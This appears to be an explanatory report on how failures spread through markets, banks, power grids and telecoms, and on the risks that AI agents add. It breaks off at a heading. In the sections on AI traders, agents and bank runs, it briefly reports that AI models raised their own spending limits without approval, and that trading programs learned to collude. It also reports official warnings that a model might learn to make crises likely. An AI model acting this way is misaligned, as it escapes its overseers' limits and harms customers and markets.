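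AI agents could prevent some of these failures. An agent that checked the fibre line at El Dorado before configuring the router might have found the fault, which the technician didn't know about. But an agent told to complete the installation might also have forced it through, as he did. Agents may also be unavailable when a network most needs repair. Microsoft's outage disrupted its own AI assistant, Copilot, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, IBTimes Australia reports. An operator whose repair agent runs in a distant data centre would lose the agent if the connection failed, much as Facebook's engineers lost their tools.

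Speed is probably the largest difference between an agent and a technician. Suppose a company is installing a faulty update on 3,600 routers, and staff need three hours to notice the fault. By then, a team that updates ten routers an hour will have installed it on 30, while an agent that updates 1,000 an hour will have installed it on 3,000. The company could avoid this by limiting the agent to the team's pace, but the whole job would then take 15 days of continuous work. The slower pace would give staff time to catch a fault that appears within hours, but it would not have helped with Microsoft's defect, which took more than three months to cause any trouble.

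## How automated decisions can disrupt markets, payments and banks

A bank or a stock market can also get into serious trouble while all its networks are working. In markets, falling prices can force investors who have borrowed money to sell, which lowers prices further. In payments, a fault at one bank can delay money owed to other banks and their customers. A bank can also run out of cash if too many depositors withdraw money at once. Software already makes many of the decisions involved. These problems need different remedies, since a trading halt, for example, doesn't help a bank that is losing deposits.

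### Forced selling

Suppose a fund holds assets of 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its investors' own money, or equity. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is ten. If the assets lose 2% of their value, they are worth 98 but the debt is still 90, so equity falls to 8 and leverage rises to 12.25. To return to a leverage of ten, the fund can hold only 80 in assets, so it must sell 18, nine times the amount it lost, and use the money to repay debt.

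That sale may lower the price again. Suppose each fund that sells 18 pushes the price down by 0.1%. If ten identical funds sell together, the price falls by another 1%. Each fund then loses 0.8 on its remaining 80 and has to sell a further 7.2, and later rounds are smaller still. If 30 funds sell, the price falls by 3% and each has to sell a further 21.6, more than the 18 it sold at first. In that case, the selling slows only after the funds have shrunk a great deal.

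| | 10 funds | 30 funds |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall that starts the selling | 2% | 2% |
| Each fund's first sale | 18 | 18 |
| Each fund's second sale | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| Total price fall by the end | about 3.6% | about 13% |
| Each fund's remaining equity (from 10) | about 6.8 | about 1.9 |

With three times as many funds, the total fall is almost four times as large. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who usually stop such a spiral early, and lenders who give a fund more time.

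Funds that use similar models are more likely to sell at the same time, because the models may pick the same shares and react to the same signals. In August 2007, several American funds that chose shares using computer models that predated modern AI lost heavily within a few days, while the overall market barely moved. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT thought the most likely explanation was that one fund had sold in a hurry and pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held.

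Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), worries that AI will make such episodes more common. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his view that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. In The National's *AI could soon handle more than half of crypto transactions* (2026), Moshe Shen of the trading firm Wintermute points out that people trade at different times of day and read economic data differently, while thousands of AI agents could react to US inflation figures almost at once. Market makers, the firms that earn money by always offering to buy and sell, might then widen the gap between their two prices, which would make every forced sale more costly for the seller.

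However, using different AI models would not solve the whole problem. The funds in the example sell because of their borrowing limit, not a model's prediction, so funds with the same shares and the same limit would all have to sell even if each used a different model.

A fall in AI companies' shares could also force investors to sell, even without any AI making a decision. Barr said hedge funds' borrowing could turn a sharp reversal in AI investments into "self-reinforcing fire sales", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*. He was less worried about direct losses because debt still finances only a limited part of the boom, and he sees the major banks' high capital as protection.

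### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% or 6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly traced the crash to a sale by one fund company. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

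High-frequency traders, whose computers may hold a position for only seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few people wanted to keep the contracts.

Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved strangely. Each pause was sensible, but together they left some shares with almost no buyers, and a few trades went through at a cent or $100,000 a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from where they had been moments before. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same futures market, including on that day. How much he contributed to the disruption is still disputed.

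Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its own trading systems. The SEC found that a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the company's eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new software switched it on. The old function had no working check for whether earlier orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades.

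Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the emergency, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight needed outside money to survive and soon merged with a rival.

Neither event involved modern AI agents. The fund's program followed one crude rule, and Knight's software kept repeating orders. An agent that could read those 97 emails might have stopped the trading, and an agent selling futures might have noticed that buyers had left. But the 2010 crash became worse when many cautious systems stopped trading at the same time, and agents that all recognise the same danger could also stop together.

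### What trading halts can do

In 2010 the futures exchange's software broke the loop by automatically stopping trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. A pause gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and to bring in money to buy if it looks low.

American stock markets now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. If the 30 funds in the example made up the whole market, trading would halt during the third fall. The funds would still have to reduce their debt, so the halt would help only if buyers or more patient lenders appeared before trading resumed.

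Trading halts can also encourage selling. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a full closure when it fell 7%. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. The system shut the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then dropped it. The two thresholds were probably too close together.

Cryptocurrency markets mostly have no such halts, and AI agents are spreading there quickly. On 10 October 2025, after an American tariff threat, trading platforms automatically closed about $19 billion of positions that customers had bought with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass. The platforms' software made these forced sales under fixed rules that would apply equally to an AI agent's positions.

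### Experiments with AI traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve System tested whether AI traders copy each other. They gave language models a laboratory task that finance professionals had done years earlier. Each trader gets a private clue about whether an asset is valuable or worthless, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. Traders herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the others.

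The models relied on their own clues more than the professionals had, so they herded less. When the researchers explicitly told them to make as much profit as possible, the models could be led to herd when following the crowd made sense. This is some evidence against the idea that AI traders naturally copy each other. But the task gave each trader a separate clue, so it did not test Shen's worry that thousands of agents could read the same inflation figure and reach the same conclusion without looking at each other.

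In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market and told language models to act as different kinds of trader, such as bargain hunters or trend followers. The models generally followed their instructions even when this lost them money. A market of such agents might therefore be as varied as the instructions people write, which would be reassuring unless people all copied the same popular prompt.

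In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied collusion among trading programs in a simulated market. The programs were relatively simple, learned by trial and error, and could not communicate. They still learned to trade cautiously and keep profits above the competitive level.

The trading programs colluded in two ways. In some markets they learned to punish rivals: when the price suggested that someone had traded aggressively, they all traded aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. In others they colluded through a shared flaw in learning. A program that had bad luck with an aggressive trade stopped trying such trades, even though they would have been profitable on average, and all the programs ended up trading cautiously. Collusion made trading harder and prices less informative. Such a market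 still works, but a large forced sale would probably move its prices further than it would without collusion.

All three studies used simulated markets. EconoTimes reports that Barr believes firms do not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading, so there is little real trading to compare with the simulations.

### Official assessments

Official concern about these risks has grown faster than the data on them. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep*, Hall discussed two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. He was then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system. In April 2025 the committee warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. It also said a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

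In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of the firms that replied used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates most current agents, so the share may well be higher now.

In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found from trading data that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed ones did so less than once a year. The AI-run funds were still few and small. Faster trading can help prices adjust, but it also means more orders in a panic, and the IMF advised authorities to review their trading halts.

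In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, named four main weaknesses linked to AI: dependence on a few technology suppliers, market participants behaving alike, cyberattacks, and poorly understood models or data. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use, partly because they lacked comparable data. In January 2026 British MPs on the Treasury Committee asked regulators to run stress tests designed around AI.

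By November 2026, 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Their reasons included cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits, so the figure is weak evidence about trading agents in particular.

### One bank's fault at other banks

On 16 November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions. The bank said the cause was a software bug on computers at its own sites and that there was no sign of a cyberattack. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* cites a report that an FBI official traced the fault to a software release earlier that day, which affected some of the bank's systems. Transactions were posting normally by about 6:30 p.m. Eastern time.

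The fault soon seemed to be at other banks too. Mint's *Major US banks face online outages* lists Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One and Truist among the banks whose customers reported problems. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* explains that payments to or from Chase slowed even when the other bank was working properly.

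Suppose a Wells Fargo customer sends $200 to a friend at Chase through Zelle, a payment service owned jointly by large American banks. Wells Fargo sends the payment, but Chase is slow to process it. The customer sees the delay in her Wells Fargo app and reports that Wells Fargo is down. People may also blame Zelle, although its network is working. Much the same happened in July 2023, when Zelle explained that its payment problems came from Chase, according to The Independent's *Unexplained outage at Chase Bank leads to interruptions at Zelle payment network*.

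Users' complaints are therefore a poor guide to where a fault is or how many people it affects. By 2 p.m., about 4,800 people had reported problems with Chase to the website Downdetector, roughly one in every 18,000 of the bank's 86 million customers. Far more may have had a payment delayed. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* notes that nobody verifies these reports and that the extent of the disruption is unclear.

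Slow payments at Chase do not explain why some Wells Fargo customers said they could not log in, or why some Bank of America customers had trouble with cash machines. These customers may have had separate, ordinary problems, or tried their apps more often because they had seen the news. Wells Fargo and Bank of America did not immediately comment, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*.

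A fault in a shared system can stop banks from reaching each other even when each bank's own systems work. In October 2023 Japan's Zengin system, which carries transfers between most of the country's banks, failed for the first time in 50 years. UPI's *Japanese banks crippled by systems outage affecting $81B of interbank transfers* (2023) reports that the failure disrupted transfers for 11 banks and more than a million customers. The $81 billion in the headline is the amount the system handles on an ordinary day, not the amount held up.

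The next month, a shared American payment system delivered some payment instructions that banks could not use. CBS News' *Customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks grappling* reports that an error had hidden names and account numbers. The banks didn't know whose accounts to credit, and some people waited days for their wages. This kind of failure would be easy to miss on a dashboard that only counts delivered messages.

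Delays become more dangerous when banks need incoming money to make their own payments. If a large bank can receive payments but not send them, money piles up there and other banks run short. In November 1985 a computer fault left the Bank of New York unable to send out government bonds and collect payment for them, though it still had to pay for bonds that kept arriving. It had to borrow more than $20 billion from the Federal Reserve overnight.

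Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee modelled such a failure with real payment data in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020). If any one of the five most active American banks could not send payments for a day, the failure would significantly affect an average of 38% of the network. Other banks could make this worse by holding on to their cash until they understood the problem. The reported trouble at Chase was much milder. It lasted for hours and slowed payments rather than stopping them all, and no other bank reported running short of cash.

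AI can interrupt payments too, for example if a fraud filter wrongly blocks thousands of them after an update. It can also let bad payments through, as Binance's transfer service did when thieves took control of it. A bank that responds to theft by making its filter stricter will also delay more legitimate payments.

### Agents and bank runs

Customers' own AI agents could also put pressure on a bank by moving deposits quickly. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) summarises this argument from Barr (2026), *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*. Until now, customers have had to order each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or signs of trouble at a bank and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop in minutes, before the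 bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

AI agents could drain a healthy bank by moving customers' deposits to banks that pay more interest. Banks can pay little interest on many deposits because moving money is a nuisance, and Mukherjee (2026) argues in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that agents will end this. Customers would benefit, but banks lend money for years on the assumption that most depositors will stay.

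Barr said that large banks had already found AI agents attempting transactions on customers' accounts when the bank could not check whether the agent was genuine or the customer had agreed. He named no banks and gave no figures, and he was speaking for himself rather than for the Federal Reserve. Nobody has reported a bank run caused by agents.

Depositors can already empty a bank quickly without AI agents. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on bond sales and said it needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day and were ready to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. Together, these amounts were about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual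 lost about $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008.

BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* attributes part of the speed of the run on Silicon Valley Bank to phone banking and social media, and adds that AI agents would remove the time people need to react. The bank's customer base also contributed to the run. About 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, and many belonged to companies that shared the same investors and talked to each other. A household with $20,000 in an insured account has much less reason to rush to withdraw its money, and a sensible agent would take that into account. An agent could even make runs less likely by spreading a customer's savings over several banks so that insurance covers the full amount.

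### Delays and limits on withdrawals

Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and can raise another $2 billion an hour by borrowing against its assets. If customers withdraw $4 billion an hour, its cash lasts seven and a half hours. If AI agents withdraw $60 billion an hour, it lasts about 15 minutes. Limiting total withdrawals to $5 billion an hour would make the cash last five hours, perhaps long enough to arrange an emergency loan from the central bank.

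A bank could also delay large transfers ordered by agents until the next morning. It would then know overnight how much cash it needed, and customers could cancel transfers they had not meant to make. Neither measure would save a bank whose assets are worth less than its debts. Both would inconvenience people with urgent bills, so a bank might exempt small payments.

Limits on withdrawals can cause the runs they are meant to prevent. Before 2020, American rules allowed certain money market funds, which many investors use like bank accounts, to block withdrawals or charge fees once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of their total. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds nearing that level, apparently to get their money out before it was restricted. The SEC later removed the link between the 30% level and the restrictions. A limit that always applies would give customers less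 reason to hurry than one that starts in a crisis.

Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, said financial institutions may need to limit AI agents' transactions, according to El Balad's *سنغافورة تحذر من مخاطر مالية جديدة مع توسع استخدام وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*. He also warned people against giving personal agents their bank logins. The central bank plans a "know your agent" standard, which would let a bank check an agent's identity and what the customer has allowed it to do. Without something like this, an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank won't apply limits meant only for agents.

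Barr wants strict authentication, proof of consent for each action and technical limits on what agents can do. Agents must not be able to change those limits themselves. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models on digital wallets, and nine could raise their own spending limits without a person's approval. A limit that the bank enforces on its own computers would be much harder for an agent to change.

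### A model of shared AI risk

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, bases its theory of these risks on a formula that banks use for loans. A bank's expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt that would be lost, times the amount owed. For an AI agent, the paper multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach.

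They then consider many agents that run on one model. Each agent's losses have an individual part, which averages out over a large group, and a common part from the shared model, which does not. They work with the average loss in the worst cases, but a simpler measure, the typical variation in the average loss per agent, shows the idea:

variation = √(common² + individual² / number of agents)

If the common part is 1 and the individual part is 3, the variation is about 3.2 for one agent, 1.4 for nine and 1.005 for 900. Adding more agents never brings it below 1. The model also has a threshold for faults that pass from agent to agent, much like the one for infections.

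Agents may also respond to one another. Suppose each agent increases its selling by a fraction of the group's average selling. Total selling doubles if that fraction is a half, and becomes five times as large if it is four-fifths. When agents follow each other more closely under stress, they can move together even if they run on different models. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a variety of models is not enough, because how agents interact also matters.

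The paper's strongest claim is that only prevention can reduce the chance of harm that nobody can undo. If such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years is about 18%, and in the paper's model no amount of monitoring changes this. Prevention could mean taking away the agent's ability to perform the action or reducing how many agents share a weakness. If it halves the yearly rate, the ten-year chance falls to about 10%. The paper also argues that each firm will spend too little on prevention because other firms bear part of the damage.

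These results are theorems, so they hold if their assumptions do. Nagaraj and Lee say their numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any real market. Their simulations mostly check the algebra. The paper is preliminary, and it does not solve the problem of measuring how often agents cause harm and how much of that harm is shared.

The claim that monitoring cannot help assumes that reviewers cannot intercept the irreversible action, an assumption that is especially important in banking. It fits a cryptocurrency transfer that settles in seconds better than a bank transfer with an overnight hold, which staff have time to stop. Trades can also sometimes be reversed, as when exchanges undid thousands of them after the flash crash. A mandatory hold would itself be a form of prevention, since it would prevent the agent from making an instant, final payment.

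The paper's main policy advice is to limit dependence on any single AI model before something goes wrong. That would help less against mistakes that models from different companies share.

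## How failures pass between power, communications and finance

Banks need electricity and a network connection to make payments. Telephone networks also need electricity, and grid operators need communications to monitor and control distant equipment. Power and communications are therefore interdependent, and a failure in one can spread to the other and back. In practice, many failures spread in only one direction, and batteries, generators and cash can delay their effects.

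### Four kinds of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructure systems into four kinds, including physical and cyber dependences. In a physical dependence, one system uses what another produces, as a mobile mast uses electricity. In a cyber dependence, a system needs information that arrives over a network. When the Galaxy 4 communications satellite failed in 1998, about 90% of American pagers stopped working, and some card payments and cash machines failed as well.

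Systems are geographically dependent when they are close enough together for one event to damage them all. On Christmas Day 2020 a man set off a bomb outside an AT&T telephone building in Nashville. The building lost mains power, and damage kept the backup generators from taking over. When the batteries ran down hours later, emergency call centres in several states lost service.

Logical dependence covers the remaining links, which work through decisions, prices or rules. In California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, a financial problem contributed to rolling blackouts. Wholesale electricity became very expensive while the state limited what the big utilities could charge their customers, so the utilities ran short of money and some generators became reluctant to sell to them.

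The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) points out that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links and pay less attention to logical ones. This is understandable, because a supplier's fear of not being paid is harder to trace than a cable. Equipment also helps less with logical links, since a diesel generator can replace the grid for a day but can't stop depositors from withdrawing their money from a bank.

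### How long batteries, generators and cash last

A power cut disables some forms of communication sooner than others. A mobile mast usually has a battery that lasts for a few hours at most, and less if many people are calling. After Hurricane Katrina, US regulators tried to require eight hours of backup power at masts, but the industry challenged the rule and it never took effect. California later ordered 72 hours in areas at high risk of wildfire. Old copper telephone lines carry power from the exchange, so a simple phone still works when the house has no electricity. Calls over fibre need a working router at home, and British rules require companies to offer vulnerable customers a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut.

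In a power cut, large data centres and telephone exchanges run on batteries for the first minutes and diesel generators for the next day or more. After that they need fuel deliveries, which depend on open roads, pumps that have electricity and a supplier who can take an order.

Grid companies need communications to monitor and control equipment remotely and to talk between control rooms. They often run their own networks, with fibre along the power lines and batteries at substations, so they can keep operating if the public telephone network fails. They need finance much less urgently. A power company that can't pay its gas supplier today will probably still get gas tomorrow, because the two companies settle their bills later.

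Shops normally need electricity and a network connection to take card payments. Some card terminals can approve small payments offline and send them to the bank afterwards, but the shop or the bank then carries the risk that the customer doesn't have the money. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for making offline card payments more widely available for essentials such as food and medicine during disruptions of up to a week. Cash needs neither electricity nor a network, but many people carry very little. In 2025 the Dutch central bank advised households to keep €70 in cash for each adult and €30 for each child, enough for about three days.

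These durations vary widely, but the usual order of magnitude is clear:

| What is missing | What replaces it | Roughly how long |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power at a data centre | Batteries, then diesel generators | Minutes, then a day or more |
| Grid power at a mobile mast | Batteries | Up to a few hours |
| Grid power for a substation's controls | Batteries | Often about eight hours |
| Network connection at a shop | Offline card approval | Hours to days, where available |
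| Card payments | Cash | A few days, for people who keep some |
| Payments by a power company | Credit from suppliers | Days to weeks |

A service that depends on several systems can run through a power cut only until the first of their backups runs out. A supermarket may have a generator with fuel for 24 hours, but if its card terminals connect through a mobile mast with a four-hour battery, online card payments stop after four hours. A one-hour power cut may therefore hardly affect payments outside the area that lost power, while a 12-hour cut can affect nearly all payments inside it.

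### A model of two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; final version in *Nature*, 2010) presents the best-known theory of such failures. It models two networks, such as power stations and communications exchanges. Each station powers one exchange, and that exchange controls the station, so if either fails, the other does too. A station or exchange also fails if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network.

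A network of six pairs is small enough to trace a failure through by hand. Power lines connect the stations in a row, in the order 1–2–3–4–6–5, and communications links connect the exchanges in the order 6–1–3–5–2–4. Station 1 then breaks down.

| Step | What fails | Pairs still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station 1 breaks down, so exchange 1 loses power | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2 | Exchange 6, whose only link was to exchange 1, is cut off, so station 6 stops | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
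| 3 | Station 5, whose only line was to station 6, is cut off, so exchange 5 stops | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Exchange 3 has now lost both its neighbours, so station 3 stops | 2, 4 |
| 5 | Stations 2 and 4 were joined only through station 3, so no cluster remains | none |

Station 1 was at the end of the row, so if the stations had not needed the exchanges, losing it would have left the other five connected. An extra link between exchanges 3 and 6 would also have stopped the cascade at the first step.

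Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for very large networks with random links. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes (stations or exchanges) that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the fraction still working at the end. For two coupled networks, their equations reduce to:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

The term e^(−kS) is the chance that a node has no link to the working cluster. A station needs such a link, and so does its exchange, which is why the bracket is squared. For a single network the formula is the same without the square. With an average of four links per node, it gives these results:

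| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working, single network | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The exact threshold for the coupled pair is 2.4554/*k*, or 61.4% when *k* is four. For a single network it is 1/*k*, or 25%. The coupled pair also collapses with much less warning. A single network shrinks gradually towards nothing, but the coupled networks still have about 31% of their nodes working at the threshold, and slightly more damage destroys the whole cluster. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) treats this abrupt collapse as the main difference between coupled and isolated networks.

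Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with unusually many links, can become a weakness when networks are coupled. Hubs hold a single network together when failures are random, but in the coupled model a hub may depend on a partner with only one link, so it can fail as easily as that partner does. A network with a few big hubs must also have more poorly connected nodes than a more even network with the same average number of links, and these nodes are disconnected first.

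The model assumes that every node has a partner and fails as soon as that partner does. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends it to networks in which only some nodes depend on a partner. If few enough nodes do, the collapse is gradual rather than sudden. A battery has a similar effect while it lasts, because it keeps an exchange working after its station has stopped.

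### The case for more connection

Failures in a real power grid don't spread as they do in this model. After one line trips, the next to fail may be hundreds of miles away. A station can also be connected to the main cluster and still have too little power. The *Nature* version of the paper illustrated the model with the Italian blackout of September 2003, but the official European investigation traced that blackout to overloaded lines on Italy's borders, with no back-and-forth failure between power and communications.

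In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014, final version 2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues replaced the simple rules with a model of power flows. They used data on the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, and disabled 5% of the nodes at random. They then varied how many of the grid's nodes were connected to a communications network. At connected nodes, a control centre could read the flows and reduce supply or demand before overloaded lines failed.

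They tried three versions. In the first, communications had reliable batteries and survived any power cut. In the second, a local power cut could disable the communications node beside it, and the chance of this rose with the share of local demand that had lost power. In both, connecting more nodes made the grid more robust, and connecting all of them was best. More connections weakened the grid only in the third version, where the loss of a communications node immediately shut down the generators and customers at that point.

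The older model could not produce the first two results because its communications network can fail but can't help operators, for example by warning them about an overloaded line. Korkali and colleagues' objection seems right for grids, but it doesn't show that they are safe. Without a communications network, the Polish grid was more fragile in the power-flow model than in a simple model of contagion.

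Their conclusion is also limited because the control centre always chose the best available action, the failures were random, and the communications network never carried a false reading or an intruder's command. They compared the results with a grid that had no central control, which makes any control look valuable. An operator who already has good control may gain much less from adding a link to one more outside supplier.

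*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) models a different kind of connection, in which two power grids can pass load to each other. A few connections helped each grid, because its neighbour could absorb some of its surplus load. In one case they cut the chance of a large cascade by 70%. Too many connections made matters worse, because each one also gave cascades in the neighbouring grid another way to spread. This model also leaves out the physics of power flow, so its best number of connections is of little use for planning links between real grids.

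### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Experts from grid operators in two unaffected countries led the 49-member panel.

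Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Spain had too little absorption available that day, for several reasons:

- Many solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. When they cut output quickly, they also absorbed less, and the voltage jumped.
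- Conventional power stations had to follow a target for reactive power only 75% of the time. They faced no financial penalty for missing it, and some fell short.
- Staff switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. Only about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room below the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves.

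Voltage had varied noticeably since 10:30. Around midday, power flows between Spain and its neighbours began to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings with pre-agreed measures, but these reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when voltage dipped during the swings.

The collapse itself took less than half a minute:

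| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three events removed about 2,000 MW of generation. Each also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. Small rooftop solar units also disconnected. Automatic load shedding started in both countries as frequency fell, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of power. It could not help much because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

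*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects two popular explanations for the blackout: too much renewable energy and too little inertia. The panel's findings support this, although the way solar and wind farms handled voltage was part of the problem. New rules and settings could change how the farms handle voltage without closing them.

### From the grid to telephones and payments

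The panel investigated the electrical failure, so evidence about its other effects comes from other sources. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report for Euronews that the blackout cut internet and telephone links, stopped trains and closed businesses. Cloudflare's traffic figures suggest that internet connections failed in two stages. Traffic in Portugal fell by about half at once, as home routers and offices lost power, and was about 90% below normal five hours later. Many mobile phone masts had probably used up their batteries by then.

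Card terminals and cash machines stopped in many places, but people with cash could still buy food from shops that opened without lights. CaixaBank estimated that household spending in Spain fell by about a third that day. People made some of the missed purchases later that week, so the lasting loss was smaller.

The failures in Iberia ran almost entirely from power to communications and then to payments, unlike those in Buldyrev's model. The grid went down before any mast's battery could run out, so a telephone failure could not have made the collapse worse. Communications could still affect the recovery, because crews at power stations and substations had to coordinate with control rooms. The panel's recommendations for restoring a grid cover communication as well as equipment.

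Spain's recovery began with imported power, which was flowing again from France over a border line by 12:44 and from Morocco by 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric stations also carried out a black start, which means restarting a grid without outside power. Operators used these sources to energise lines to other power stations, then reconnected customers in stages to keep supply and demand in balance.

Portugal borders only Spain, so it could not get help until Spain had partly recovered. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's first attempts at a black start failed. Two stations succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, and the first line from Spain returned at 18:36. Portugal's main grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the same maximum durations, though UKERC says the last customers got power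 back after about 17 hours.

A year after the blackout, a Portuguese parliamentary group concluded that the government had relied on "intuition" in the first minutes. According to Euronews' *'It felt like the world was ending'* (2026), the group wants hospitals, nursing homes and emergency services to have 72 hours of backup energy, and other critical sites to have at least 24. A 24-hour supply would have lasted twice as long as the blackout did in Portugal, but providing that much backup for every mobile mast would be expensive.

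### Rogers, July 2022

A communications failure can stop payments even when the power supply is working. Early on 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, removed a filter that limited how much routing information reached the routers at the core of its network. The routers received more than they could handle and crashed. More than 12 million customers lost service, most of them for about a day.

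Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network, depended on Rogers, so debit payments failed across the country, even for people whose banks and telephone companies were working normally. Shops took cash and credit cards instead where they could.

Many Rogers customers also could not reach the emergency services. A mobile phone that has no signal from its own network can normally place an emergency call through another. But Rogers' masts still had power and kept transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry the call. If the masts had stopped transmitting, some of those calls would probably have got through.

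Engineers had trouble diagnosing the fault because they reached the routers over the same network, and many of them used Rogers phones. A later review for the Canadian regulator found that the company had lowered its risk rating for the work after earlier stages went well. Rogers promised to separate its mobile and fixed networks, Interac added a second supplier, and Canadian telephone companies agreed to carry each other's emergency calls in a major outage. Interac needed another network that did not depend on Rogers, since generators would not have helped with this failure.

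### Viasat, February 2022

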